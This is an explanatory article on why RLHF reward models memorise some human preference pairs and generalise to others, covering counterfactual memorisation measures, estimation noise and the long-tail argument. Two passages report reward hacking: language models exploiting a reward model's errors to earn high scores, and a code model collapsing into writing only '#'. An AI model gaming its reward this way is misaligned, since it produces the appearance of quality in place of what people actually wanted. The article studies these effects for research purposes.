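# Why reward models memorise some preference pairs and generalise to others

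## Reward models and what it means to memorise a preference

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how highly people would rate the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, receives a score for each one, and learns to write responses that score higher. People cannot grade everything the language model writes during training, so they judge a limited number of responses, and a reward model trained on those judgments grades the rest.

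The judgments are usually preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the one a person preferred (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). After training, a reward model ranks most of its training pairs the way the person did. It would have ranked many of these correctly even without training on them, because other pairs had taught it what people tend to like. It ranks some correctly only because those exact pairs were in its training data. Researchers have only recently begun to study why a given pair ends up in one group or the other. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, knew of no earlier work on memorisation in reward models specifically.

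### From judgments to scores

A preference pair often has little to do with right and wrong. To illustrate style, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One response briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another sympathises first, then gives similar advice more gently. Many annotators would presumably pick the warmer one, some would not, and neither choice is a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels more generally as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

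Teams collect pairs in different ways. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method much later work followed, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Every two responses in a ranking make a pair, so a ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

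The standard reward model is a language model with an added linear layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or piece of a word) into one number. Reward models vary widely in size. Verhoeven and colleagues built theirs on a model with one billion parameters, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports one built on a model with 72 billion.

To get from scores to preferences, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have also used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Then

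P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss, −log P, over all the pairs.

If the chosen response in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person had preferred the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy that developers train from comparisons, and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device.

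The formula also determines how strongly each pair affects training. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P − 1, so its size is 0.31 for the pair above and 0.69 for the same pair reversed. At a gap of 4, the probability is 0.98 and the slope is close to zero. Training therefore responds most to the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The model can reduce the loss on such a pair by changing something general about how it scores responses, or by changing the scores of those two texts and leaving everything else mostly alone. If both changes produce the same gap, the loss on that pair is the same.

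*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with chatbot arenas, websites where people vote between the answers of rival chatbots. In the arena it cites, about 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons per model on average. That is enough data to estimate a score for each model directly. In preference data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response from its results alone, and such scores would not cover responses that nobody had yet written. A useful reward model therefore has to score responses by features that recur across texts.

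But a large network can also learn features that don't recur. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which neural networks fitted large datasets perfectly after researchers had replaced the labels with random ones. The random labels followed no rule, so the networks must have stored them case by case. The Bradley-Terry loss does not stop a reward model from storing a person's choice between two answers in the same way.

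### Memorising a single pair

A reward model has memorised a preference when it ranks the pair correctly only because it trained on that pair. "Correctly" means in agreement with the dataset's label, even if the annotator clicked the wrong button. Usynin and colleagues credit Vitaly Feldman with the first unified definition of memorisation, as the influence of a training example on the model's prediction for that example. In principle, one can measure this influence by training the same kind of model many times with the example and many times without it, then comparing how well the two groups do on it. Verhoeven and colleagues applied the idea to preference pairs as a graded quantity called counterfactual memorisation.

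Two invented pairs show the extremes. In the first, a user asks how long to boil an egg. The chosen response gives times for soft and hard eggs, and the rejected response is random characters. Any competent reward model will rank this pair correctly even if the pair is deleted from its training data, because it can learn from thousands of other pairs that people prefer an answer to gibberish.

In the other, a user wants a name for a café. One response suggests "Marlow" and the other "Juniper", in otherwise identical sentences, and the person comparing them picks "Marlow" because it was her grandfather's name. No other pair in the dataset helps predict this choice. A model that has not trained on this pair can only guess, giving "Marlow" a probability of around 0.5, while a model that has trained on it for long enough might reach 0.9. The difference comes entirely from training on the pair.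 Most real pairs fall between the egg and café examples, so a graded measure of memorisation suits them better than a yes or no.

### Overfitting, recitation and shortcuts

People use "memorise" for several other things that happen in trained models, and most often confuse it with overfitting. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while its performance on new data stalls or gets worse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) shows this in a reward model trained on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost in step during the first epoch (one pass through the data). After that, training accuracy kept rising, while test accuracy stopped improving and even declined somewhat. Lambert accordingly gives a single epoch as the usual practice. Even one epoch can lead to overfitting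 if responses repeat within it. The InstructGPT team saw this when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together, because each response then took part in several separate updates.

Overfitting is a property of the whole model, measured with averages. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) measures generalisation in the usual way, as the share of unseen pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Subtracting that share from the training accuracy gives a gap for the model but doesn't show which pairs contribute to it. This is one reason Usynin and colleagues object to equating the gap with memorisation, and they conclude that the two are distinct phenomena. Memorisation can also begin before overfitting. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) cites findings of memorisation in language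 models that were not overfitting, and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) also concludes that memorisation does not require overfitting. A reward model that stops training after one epoch, at its best validation score, may still have memorised some of its pairs.

In work on language models and privacy, "memorise" usually means reproducing training text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied models that do this when given the right prompt. A standard reward model cannot reproduce text because it outputs only a number. The worry is that a language model trained to maximise its scores might indirectly learn the reward model's training texts.

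Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*. They had a language model write 6,554 short Python programs, then trained one code-completion model directly on them. For a second model, they included the programs in a reward model's training data and used the reward model's scores to train the code-completion model by reinforcement learning, showing it only the opening part of each program. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given that opening, produced a near-copy of what came next and a control model that had never trained on the programs did not. The directly trained model memorised 17.6% of the general examples, compared with 0.9% for the model trained through the reward model. For a subset in which the researchers had planted invented file paths that looked like personal information, the rates were 50% and 0%.

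So hardly any text leaked through to the language model, but the reward models had still learned from the data. Those trained on the file-path examples gave clearly higher scores to the ones labelled good than to the ones labelled bad, while a reward model that had not trained on them scored the two groups almost alike. A reward model can thus learn its training labels even when the language model recites almost none of the text. It is harder to tell whether the reward models had memorised individual examples in the sense that matters for preferences. They learned from single completions labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The planted paths also came from a list of only 100, each of which appeared in about 15 programs, so a model could separate good from bad by learning that paths of that sort score well, without storing any one program.

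The same experiments also produced an example of the remaining confusion. When the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, it collapsed into writing only "#", the character that opens a comment in Python. Their plausible guess is that the reward model had come to associate comments with high scores. In the general examples, the "good" completion was a line picked at random from the program, 40 to 50% of the lines were comments, and every one of these examples carried a good label.

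A shortcut is a feature that goes with approval in the data without being a reason for it. Learning a shortcut looks like rote learning, since in both cases the model has not learned what people care about, but a shortcut carries over to unseen data. Suppose a reward model has learned that longer responses win. It will correctly rank a pair in which the person preferred the longer response, even without training on that pair, so by definition it has not memorised the pair but generalised, though for a bad reason. If the person preferred the shorter response, the shortcut gives the wrong ranking, and the model can get that pair right only by learning something better or by storing the exception. Verhoeven and colleagues use "memorise" a little loosely, for shortcuts as well as pairs, but they measure memorisation of pairs.

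### Why the split matters

Memorisation is not a fault in itself. As Usynin and colleagues present it, Feldman's argument is that memorisation can help because many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases that look nothing like the rest. If a preference dataset has only one pair about reading knitting charts, general rules may help little with it, and a model that stores the pair will probably do better on the next question about knitting charts. The evidence they cite comes from large image and text datasets, so it applies to preferences only by analogy. But during training, a rare but informative example is statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one, so a model that stores rare examples will tend to store mislabelled ones too.

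Memorisation can hide how poorly a reward model ranks responses it has never seen. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 training pairs correctly, 25 of them by rote. On unseen pairs, it would rank roughly 65 in 100 correctly. In RLHF, the reward model mostly has to score unseen responses, because the language model keeps writing new ones, and the language model can exploit its errors on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025) describes how language models come to fit the peculiarities of a reward function and earn high scores with behaviour that does not generalise. In the example, a test on unseen pairs would reveal the lower average accuracy, but not which 25 training pairs the model had learned by rote or what they had in common.

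## Measuring whether a preference pair was memorised

A reward model may give the preferred response a probability of 0.95 either because it memorised the pair or because it generalised to it. Telling these apart requires comparing the model with others that never trained on the pair.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put this comparison into a formula for classifiers, which are models that assign a label (say, "cat") to an input (say, a photograph). Write S for the training set, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th example and its label, and A for the training algorithm, including its random choices, such as the starting weights. The memorisation of example i is then

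mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without example i].

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are taken over repeated training runs with fresh random choices. Suppose that 98% of the models trained on all of S label a certain photograph "cat", but only 30% of those trained without it do. Its memorisation is then 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Feldman considers a label memorised when this value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Averaged over the examples and over possible datasets, memorisation equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, which is a measure of overfitting, so the formula splits that gap into contributions from individual examples.

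### From one missing example to random subsets

Measuring memorisation directly from the definition takes too many training runs to be practical. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating one example's value with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs without that example. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about 5 million runs.

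They solved this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Each model then counts as "trained with" the examples in its subset and "trained without" the rest, so the same set of models can be used to measure every example. The number of runs therefore depends on the desired precision, not the size of the dataset. They still trained 4,000 models for each of two smaller image datasets and 2,000 for ImageNet, a large one. The shortcut also slightly changes what is measured, which becomes the average effect of adding an example to a random part of the data instead of to all the rest. An example with only one or two similar examples in the dataset will sometimes be in a subset without them, so it may look more memorised than it would under the original definition.

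Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. A document has no single label, so they replaced label accuracy with the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and for each document compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Later work, such as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), uses essentially the same definition.

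Two of their results matter for preference pairs. First, among documents with near-copies elsewhere in the data, memorisation fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). This makes sense because a model that hadn't trained on a document had probably trained on a copy of it. An example's memorisation score depends on the rest of the dataset, so the same preference pair could score high in one dataset and low in another. Second, the hardest documents, which were often badly formatted or in foreign languages, also had low memorisation scores, because even the models that trained on them predicted them poorly.

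So a low score may mean that models predict a document well even without training on it, or that they predict it poorly even after training on it. To distinguish these cases, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, plotted the two terms of the subtraction against each other. They trained 40 machine translation models on random halves of the data, then measured how probable each recorded translation was for models that had trained on that sentence pair and for models that had not.

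Their English–Dutch examples show that the difference between the scores with and without training can be small because the models failed to learn an example. A nearly word-for-word translation of a sentence about leaving empty rows and columns scored 0.85 with training and 0.55 without, a difference of 0.30. A translation that dropped the words "had our little adventure" from a sentence about Alaska scored 0.80 and 0.22, a difference of 0.58. A third translation, which confused "lie" with "life", scored 0.28 and 0.14. Its difference of 0.14 is the smallest of the three because the models hadn't learned it, even after 100 passes through the data.

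### Three numbers for a preference pair

Verhoeven and colleagues adapted the method to reward models. Their measure of success is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded preference. For each pair they estimated

- training memorisation, TM: the average of this probability over models that trained on the pair;
- test generalisation, TG: the average over models that did not;
- counterfactual memorisation, CM = TM − TG.

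A memorisation map plots each preference pair with TM on the horizontal axis and TG on the vertical axis. For pairs on the diagonal, training on the pair makes no difference. CM increases towards the bottom right corner, (1, 0), where models are always right if they were trained on the pair and always wrong if they weren't.

Consider three invented pairs.

| How models rank the pair | TM | TG | CM |
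|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, but only after training on it | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctly either way | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Wrongly either way | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The pair at (0.95, 0.30) is a clear case of memorisation. Training on the rest of the dataset leads the models to prefer the wrong response, and they prefer the right one only when the pair itself is included. The café-name pair from the previous section, at roughly (0.9, 0.5), is a milder case, because training on the rest of the data gives the models no preference either way.

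The pairs at (0.95, 0.93) and (0.35, 0.33) have the same CM for different reasons. The models can learn the first preference from other pairs, so training on the pair itself adds little. On the second, they lean towards the rejected response, and repeated training on the recorded answer hardly changes that. Someone who sorted a dataset by CM would find both pairs together at the bottom of the list and might wrongly conclude that the models had generalised to both. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse TM, TG and CM separately.

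CM also cannot exceed 1 − TG, because TM cannot exceed 1. A pair with a TG of 0.93 has a CM of at most 0.07, however strongly the model stores it, while a pair with a TG of 0.30 can reach 0.70. If one measures difficulty by held-out performance, a finding that hard pairs have higher CM than easy pairs is partly a result of this limit.

### Two datasets and 25 training runs

Verhoeven and colleagues drew their pairs from two public datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the replies. Both datasets were designed to cover socially and culturally varied users, and they include a good deal of information about those users.

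PRISM has about 1,400 users from 38 countries and yields 57,900 preference pairs. On the first turn of a conversation, users saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models. The model that wrote the response they rated highest then supplied both candidates on each later turn. Users rated every response from 1 to 100, so any two responses with different ratings make a pair, and the difference between the ratings shows how strongly the user preferred one to the other.

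In Community Alignment, by contrast, a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all the responses, with a sampling method meant to make them differ in stance. Users saw four responses per turn and picked only the best, which gives three pairs per turn (the winner against each of the others) and no ranking among the losers. Verhoeven and colleagues used a balanced, English-only part of the dataset, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States.

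For each dataset they trained 25 reward models, all starting from the same one-billion-parameter language model. Each user's data was included in 20 of the runs and left out of the other five. TM for a pair is the average over the 20 models trained on that user's data, and TG is the average over the other five. Each run leaves out about a fifth of the users, which is roughly 280 people for PRISM.

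Each training run included either all of a user's pairs or none of them. The stated purpose was to stop a person's preferences from leaking between training and test data, but the rule also stops a model from inferring a held-out pair from the same user's other pairs. Suppose a PRISM user rated response A above B and B above C. If the researchers had assigned single pairs to runs at random, many models would have trained on "A over B" and "B over C" while "A over C" counted as unseen, even though ranking it correctly would take little generalisation.

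Leaving out whole users makes the measured quantity differ from Feldman's definition. Each user left out removes an average of about 41 pairs in PRISM and about 178 in Community Alignment (pairs divided by users). The CM of a pair is therefore, strictly, the effect of training on it together with everything else the same person contributed. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge the risk of mistaking differences between users for differences between pairs, but consider it unlikely that this happened, because CM varied far more among one user's pairs than between users.

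The researchers also had to decide which users to leave out together. If two users are absent from the same five runs, every model trains on both users or neither. If the two have similar tastes, some of what looks like memorisation of one user's pairs then actually comes from removing the other's. On average, two users share about one of their five absences, but with random assignment some share four or even all five. To minimise this overlap, the researchers searched through 2,000 rounds of reassignment and got the maximum down to three.

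### A crowded corner and an accuracy of 63%

On both maps, most pairs lie below the diagonal, as expected if training on a pair helps a model rank it. Most also lie on the right-hand side, where TM is high. Pairs with high CM are rare, and the densest cluster is near (1, 1). A few pairs have a negative CM, meaning that models did slightly worse on them after training on them. These pairs also tend to lie near (1, 1), and Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise.

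The same reward models were only 63% accurate on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. These figures are presumably for held-out pairs, because the paper compares them with the best scores from earlier in training, 65% and 72%. Such low accuracy is hard to reconcile with the concentration of pairs in the corner where the models judge unseen pairs correctly almost every time.

The densest spot on a map doesn't necessarily contain most of the pairs, and the definition of TG limits how many it can contain. TG is the average of five probabilities, each at most 1. If the average is at least 0.9, the five sum to at least 4.5, so none can be below 0.5, and all five held-out models must have ranked the pair correctly. Pairs with a TG of 0.9 or more therefore have a held-out accuracy of 100%. Their share of a dataset can't exceed its overall held-out accuracy, so they make up at most 63% of PRISM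 and 69% of Community Alignment.

They probably make up a good deal less. Suppose that 40% of PRISM pairs have a TG that high. They contribute 40 of the 63 points of accuracy, so the other 60% of pairs must supply the remaining 23. That means the models rank only 38% of those other pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Once the cluster holds more than 26% of PRISM pairs (38% for Community Alignment), models that haven't trained on the remaining pairs must rank most of them wrongly. The two findings are consistent if the map has a tight cluster of pairs that the models rank correctly without training on them, and a thin scatter, covering much more of the area, of pairs that they mostly rank wrongly.

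The logistic function makes the cluster look even tighter. A score gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, so all the pairs that the models rank confidently and correctly fall in the same small corner, however much their gaps differ. Averaging places the pairs on which the five held-out models disagree nearer the middle, where they are more spread out.

### How far to trust one pair's position

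An average over five models is a shaky thing. To see how shaky, suppose that each model simply scores 1 if it ranks the pair correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and that models of this kind are right with probability q. The average over k independent models then has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/k).

In the worst case, q = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/5) = 0.22 for TG and √(0.25/20) = 0.11 for TM. CM is the difference between the two, so their squared standard errors add, and its standard error is √(0.05 + 0.0125) = 0.25. With q = 0.9, the three standard errors are 0.13, 0.07 and 0.15.

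An error of 0.25 is large on a scale where most pairs have a CM close to 0. Suppose each held-out model has a 50% chance of getting a pair right. In one case out of 32, all five would get it right, and the pair would seem perfectly predictable. In six cases out of 32 (19%), at most one would get it right, and the pair would seem to contradict the rest of the data. The pairs with the highest CM will therefore include some whose held-out models did badly by chance, and the CM of those pairs would tend to shrink on a fresh set of runs.

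Four-fifths of the error variance in CM comes from TG, because so few models leave out any given pair. Including each user's data in 13 of the 25 runs and leaving it out of the other 12 would reduce the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.20, and every model would have to train on about half the data.

Earlier studies used many more runs. The last column below applies the same right-or-wrong calculation, with q = 0.5, to each design.

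| Study | Runs | Runs with a given example | Runs without it | Standard error of CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Zhang, smaller image datasets | 4,000 | about 2,800 | about 1,200 | 0.02 |
| Zhang and colleagues, text | 400 | about 100 | about 300 | 0.06 |
| Dankers and colleagues, translation | 40 | about 20 | about 20 | 0.16 |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, preferences | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

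The last column is too pessimistic for the three studies of text, because none of them scored examples as right or wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues averaged probabilities, which can only reduce the error. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean q has a variance of at most q(1 − q), and reaches that limit only if it is always exactly 0 or 1. If the held-out models' probabilities for a pair vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of TG is 0.2/√5 = 0.09 instead of 0.22. If they swing between 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.18. Averaging therefore reduces the error less when the reward models' probabilities are more extreme, and they tend to become more extreme the longer a model trains on its pairs.

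Averaging probabilities also slightly changes what TG measures, because the average depends on the models' confidence as well as their rankings. If every held-out model gives a pair a probability of 0.6, its TG is 0.6, even though all of them rank it correctly.

On average, two of the 25 runs share 79% of their training users. This overlap matters little for estimating how models trained on random parts of PRISM behave, because the runs are fair samples of such models and the formula above holds well enough. It matters more for estimating how reward models would rank the pair after training on answers from a fresh set of people. The 25 models share most of their data and their starting point, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If any two models have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over k of them is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the value for independent models. For five models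 and a made-up correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the standard error of TG rises from 0.22 to 0.39. Extra runs on the same data would barely reduce it. CM is affected less than this suggests, because peculiarities of the dataset affect both TM and TG and partly cancel in the subtraction.

One can also check reliability directly by computing the scores twice, from separate sets of models. Dankers and colleagues compared CM from their first 20 models with CM from the other 20 and found a correlation of 0.94, much higher than expected from the right-or-wrong calculation. But their scores average over all the tokens in a sentence as well as over models, whereas a preference pair gives only one probability per model. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings by memorisation varied noticeably between small sets of models and began to settle only at around 100 to 200 models.

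The closest thing to such a check for reward models is a smaller repeat of the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model. Each pair was in the training data for eight runs and absent from two. All three measures correlated strongly with the original ones. TM agreed best and TG showed more scatter, as one would expect from averages over only two held-out models per pair. The comparison can't separate noise from real differences between the two model sizes, but the correlations would have been weak if the original scores had been mostly noise.

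Verhoeven and colleagues warn that their estimates of TG, and so of CM, may have a large variance, so one shouldn't read much into the position of any single pair. Averages over thousands of pairs are much more reliable because most of the error cancels, but less so than the number of pairs implies. All the pairs from one user depend on the same five held-out models, so if those models happen to be poor, the user's pairs all shift together.

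### Cheaper measures and what they capture

Even 25 runs are a lot for a reward model with 70 billion parameters, so researchers have looked for substitutes, but most of these measure something other than CM.

Some methods rely on training dynamics, meaning what happens to an example during a single training run. They record the average probability the model gives to the right answer across epochs, how much that probability fluctuates, or how often it falls after rising. Dankers and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the coordinates on their map from surface features alone, such as sentence length and word frequency. It learned from English–German data, and its predictions for the other language pairs had correlations of around 0.7 with the true values and were off by about 0.1 on average. Adding signals from one training run improved the predictions further. They may well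 be good enough for a rough first sorting of a large dataset, but the small network had to learn from the scores of the full set of 40 models, so this approach does not entirely avoid the need to train many models.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related measure that counts how often a model classifies an example correctly during one training run. This count has a correlation of 0.85 with the "consistency score", which requires many retrainings. However, Feldman and Zhang note that the consistency score, which is TG in the terms used here, is the held-out half of their own estimator.

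Image classification models fit nearly every training example, so TM is close to 1 and CM is close to 1 − TG. Reward models don't fit every preference, so 1 − TG can greatly overstate CM. For the pair at (0.35, 0.33), 1 − TG is 0.67, which would put it near the top of a list of memorised pairs, but its CM is only 0.02.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of map that needs no retraining. It scores each response to a prompt with a language model acting as judge, with an existing reward model, or by its similarity to a reference answer from a strong model. It then plots the average of the scores against their variance. With only two responses, the variance is the square of half the difference, so ranking pairs by variance is the same as ranking them by the size of the score gap. For example, scores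 of 0.9 and 0.7 have the same variance (0.01) as scores of 0.3 and 0.1, but their average is 0.8 rather than 0.2.

Lee and colleagues built the map to choose training data, and it sometimes works well for this. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the third of UltraFeedback (a dataset labelled by GPT-4) with high averages and low variance. With one training method, the model won 25.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 17.5% after training on the full dataset. With another method, the two results were about equal (17.7% and 18.2%), and on a dataset with human labels the differences were very small.

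The map cannot measure memorisation, though, because a pair's position does not depend on which response the person chose. The café names "Marlow" and "Juniper", for example, would presumably get similar scores, and the pair would stay in the same place whichever name the customer had picked. Lee and colleagues use the labels in a later step to flag examples as possible mistakes when the labels disagree with the scores. A flag shows that a judge would have chosen differently from the annotator, but not whether a reward model trained on the example memorised the annotator's choice or failed to learn it.

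Influence estimates come closest to the original idea of Feldman and Zhang, who treat memorisation as self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's performance on that same example. Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, approximate this effect from a single trained model. They combine the slope of the loss on the example with the curvature of the loss over the whole training set to predict what would happen if the example counted for slightly less. This predicts the effect of a small change to a finished model, whereas CM compares models whose training differed from the start. According to Li and colleagues, the approximation gets worse in deep networks, where the loss surface lacks the simple bowl shape the method assumes and the curvature is hard to estimate.

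Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut of their own. They trained an image classifier once on all the data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. This took far less computation, but it completely failed to detect memorised examples. They attribute the failure to most of the memorisation happening in the deeper layers, which had already seen every example before the retraining began. The same shortcut would be easy to apply to a standard reward model, because its score comes from a single linear layer on top of a language model. If the result for images carries over, retraining only that layer would make almost every pair look as though the model had generalised to it.

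## The candidate explanations and how they are tested

A memorisation map shows which pairs reward models get right only after training on them, but not why they memorise those pairs. Feldman points out that neural networks typically fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new ones right. The classical theory of machine learning doesn't explain why a model should need to memorise anything. In that theory, a good model learns the patterns in its data and ignores the noise. Developers should tune training to prevent the model from fitting odd or mislabelled examples, because fitting them would make it more complicated without making it more accurate on new data.

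### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that rare cases limit accuracy more than noisy labels do. A class like "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as different species, close-ups, birds half hidden in leaves, and birds against the sky. A few are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution its long tail. A learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is, and it may be unable to label one accurately until it has trained on at least one example from it.

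In a dataset of n images, some subpopulations will have exactly one representative. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, memorising its representative's label improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation, which reduces the overall error by roughly 1/n. If the image is an outlier of a kind that will almost never recur, memorising its label gains nothing. The algorithm has only one example in either case, so it cannot distinguish the two. It can avoid memorising outliers only by also not memorising the rare cases that will recur. In long-tailed data, those cases make up a sizeable share of the data the model will encounter, so an algorithm has to memorise both to come close to the best possible accuracy.

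Feldman proves that each lone example that an algorithm fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The chance that a subpopulation turns up exactly once in n draws is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is simply the average frequency of the subpopulations that turned up once.

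His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the labels of these lone examples gets a tenth of them right, so it mislabels about 15% of the dataset. This lowers its accuracy by 0.15 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error in this example is about 15%.

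The same reasoning covers some mislabelled examples. If a mislabelled image is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the data reveals the mistake, so the algorithm should memorise the label as long as such labels are more likely to be right than wrong. But if the image has many correctly labelled neighbours, the algorithm can infer the true label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. In Feldman's extension to noisy labels, the benefit of memorising a label shrinks as the gap between its probability and that of the next most likely label narrows.

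The long-tail argument is weaker for preference data because people often disagree about which of two responses is better, whereas Feldman has in mind benchmarks with few wrong labels. Suppose that 70% of people would agree with a recorded preference. The margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so memorising the preference brings only two-fifths of the benefit it would bring if everyone agreed. At 50% it brings none. The argument therefore explains why a reward model would memorise rare preferences that most people share, but not why it would memorise those on which people are evenly split.

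### What image classifiers memorised

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument in 2020. About 32% of the training images in ImageNet had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average. In the examples they inspected, images with scores close to 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores close to 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled images.

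They also searched for memorised training images that each raised the accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such links, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended on a single training image. In CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, they found 1,015 links and retrained the classifier without the linked training images. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the linked test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Some links are artefacts, since the strongest almost always joined near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But over 80% were weaker, and most of these joined images that looked alike but did not come from the same series.

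This is good evidence that memorising rare images helps with other rare images. However, it comes from data with mostly correct labels, and an image can have a high memorisation score either because it is rare and useful or because it is mislabelled.

### Separating the rare from the wrong

Li and colleagues argue that research on memorisation has confused class imbalance (too few examples of a whole class), atypicality (valid but unusual examples within a class) and noise (wrong labels or corrupted inputs). Methods that suppress memorisation to keep out noise also discard atypical examples, which can make a model less accurate for minorities. Their survey describes an earlier proposal for distinguishing atypical examples from noise, based on two checks. Different models tend to agree on a valid rare example, and small malicious changes to the input seldom alter their predictions, whereas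 outliers fail both checks.

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) treats rarity and noise as separate quantities. In its theory, each example combines a few features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². A model that fits the training data can learn the weights of some features that appeared only once. When a test example combines t such features, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t, even if the features never occurred together in training. Rarity alone does little damage, because a single example without noise can be enough to learn a feature's weight. If the example's label is noisy, that noise carries over into the learned weight.

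Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, and mixed in images of other characters that each appeared only once. Networks that memorised the training data could handle new sums containing two of those characters, if they processed each image separately. Networks regularised strongly enough to prevent memorisation did much worse. But σ² is presumably far larger in preference data, because a preference label is one person's choice between two texts, whereas a sum has an exact answer.

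Other researchers have looked for a signal of memorisation inside a single trained model. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to a network's internal activations and record how much noise it takes before the network gives its original answer in no more than half of the trials. Images with high memorisation scores need little noise, and the average amount also falls as the researchers randomise more of the training labels. The measure takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but atypical images and wrong labels both seem to lower it. Separating them requires information about the examples themselves.

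### What each explanation predicts

Preference pairs have more possible explanations to separate, because people can disagree about a pair without anyone being wrong. Each candidate explanation makes predictions about TM (how well models rank a pair after training on it), TG (how well they rank it without training on it) and CM (TM minus TG).

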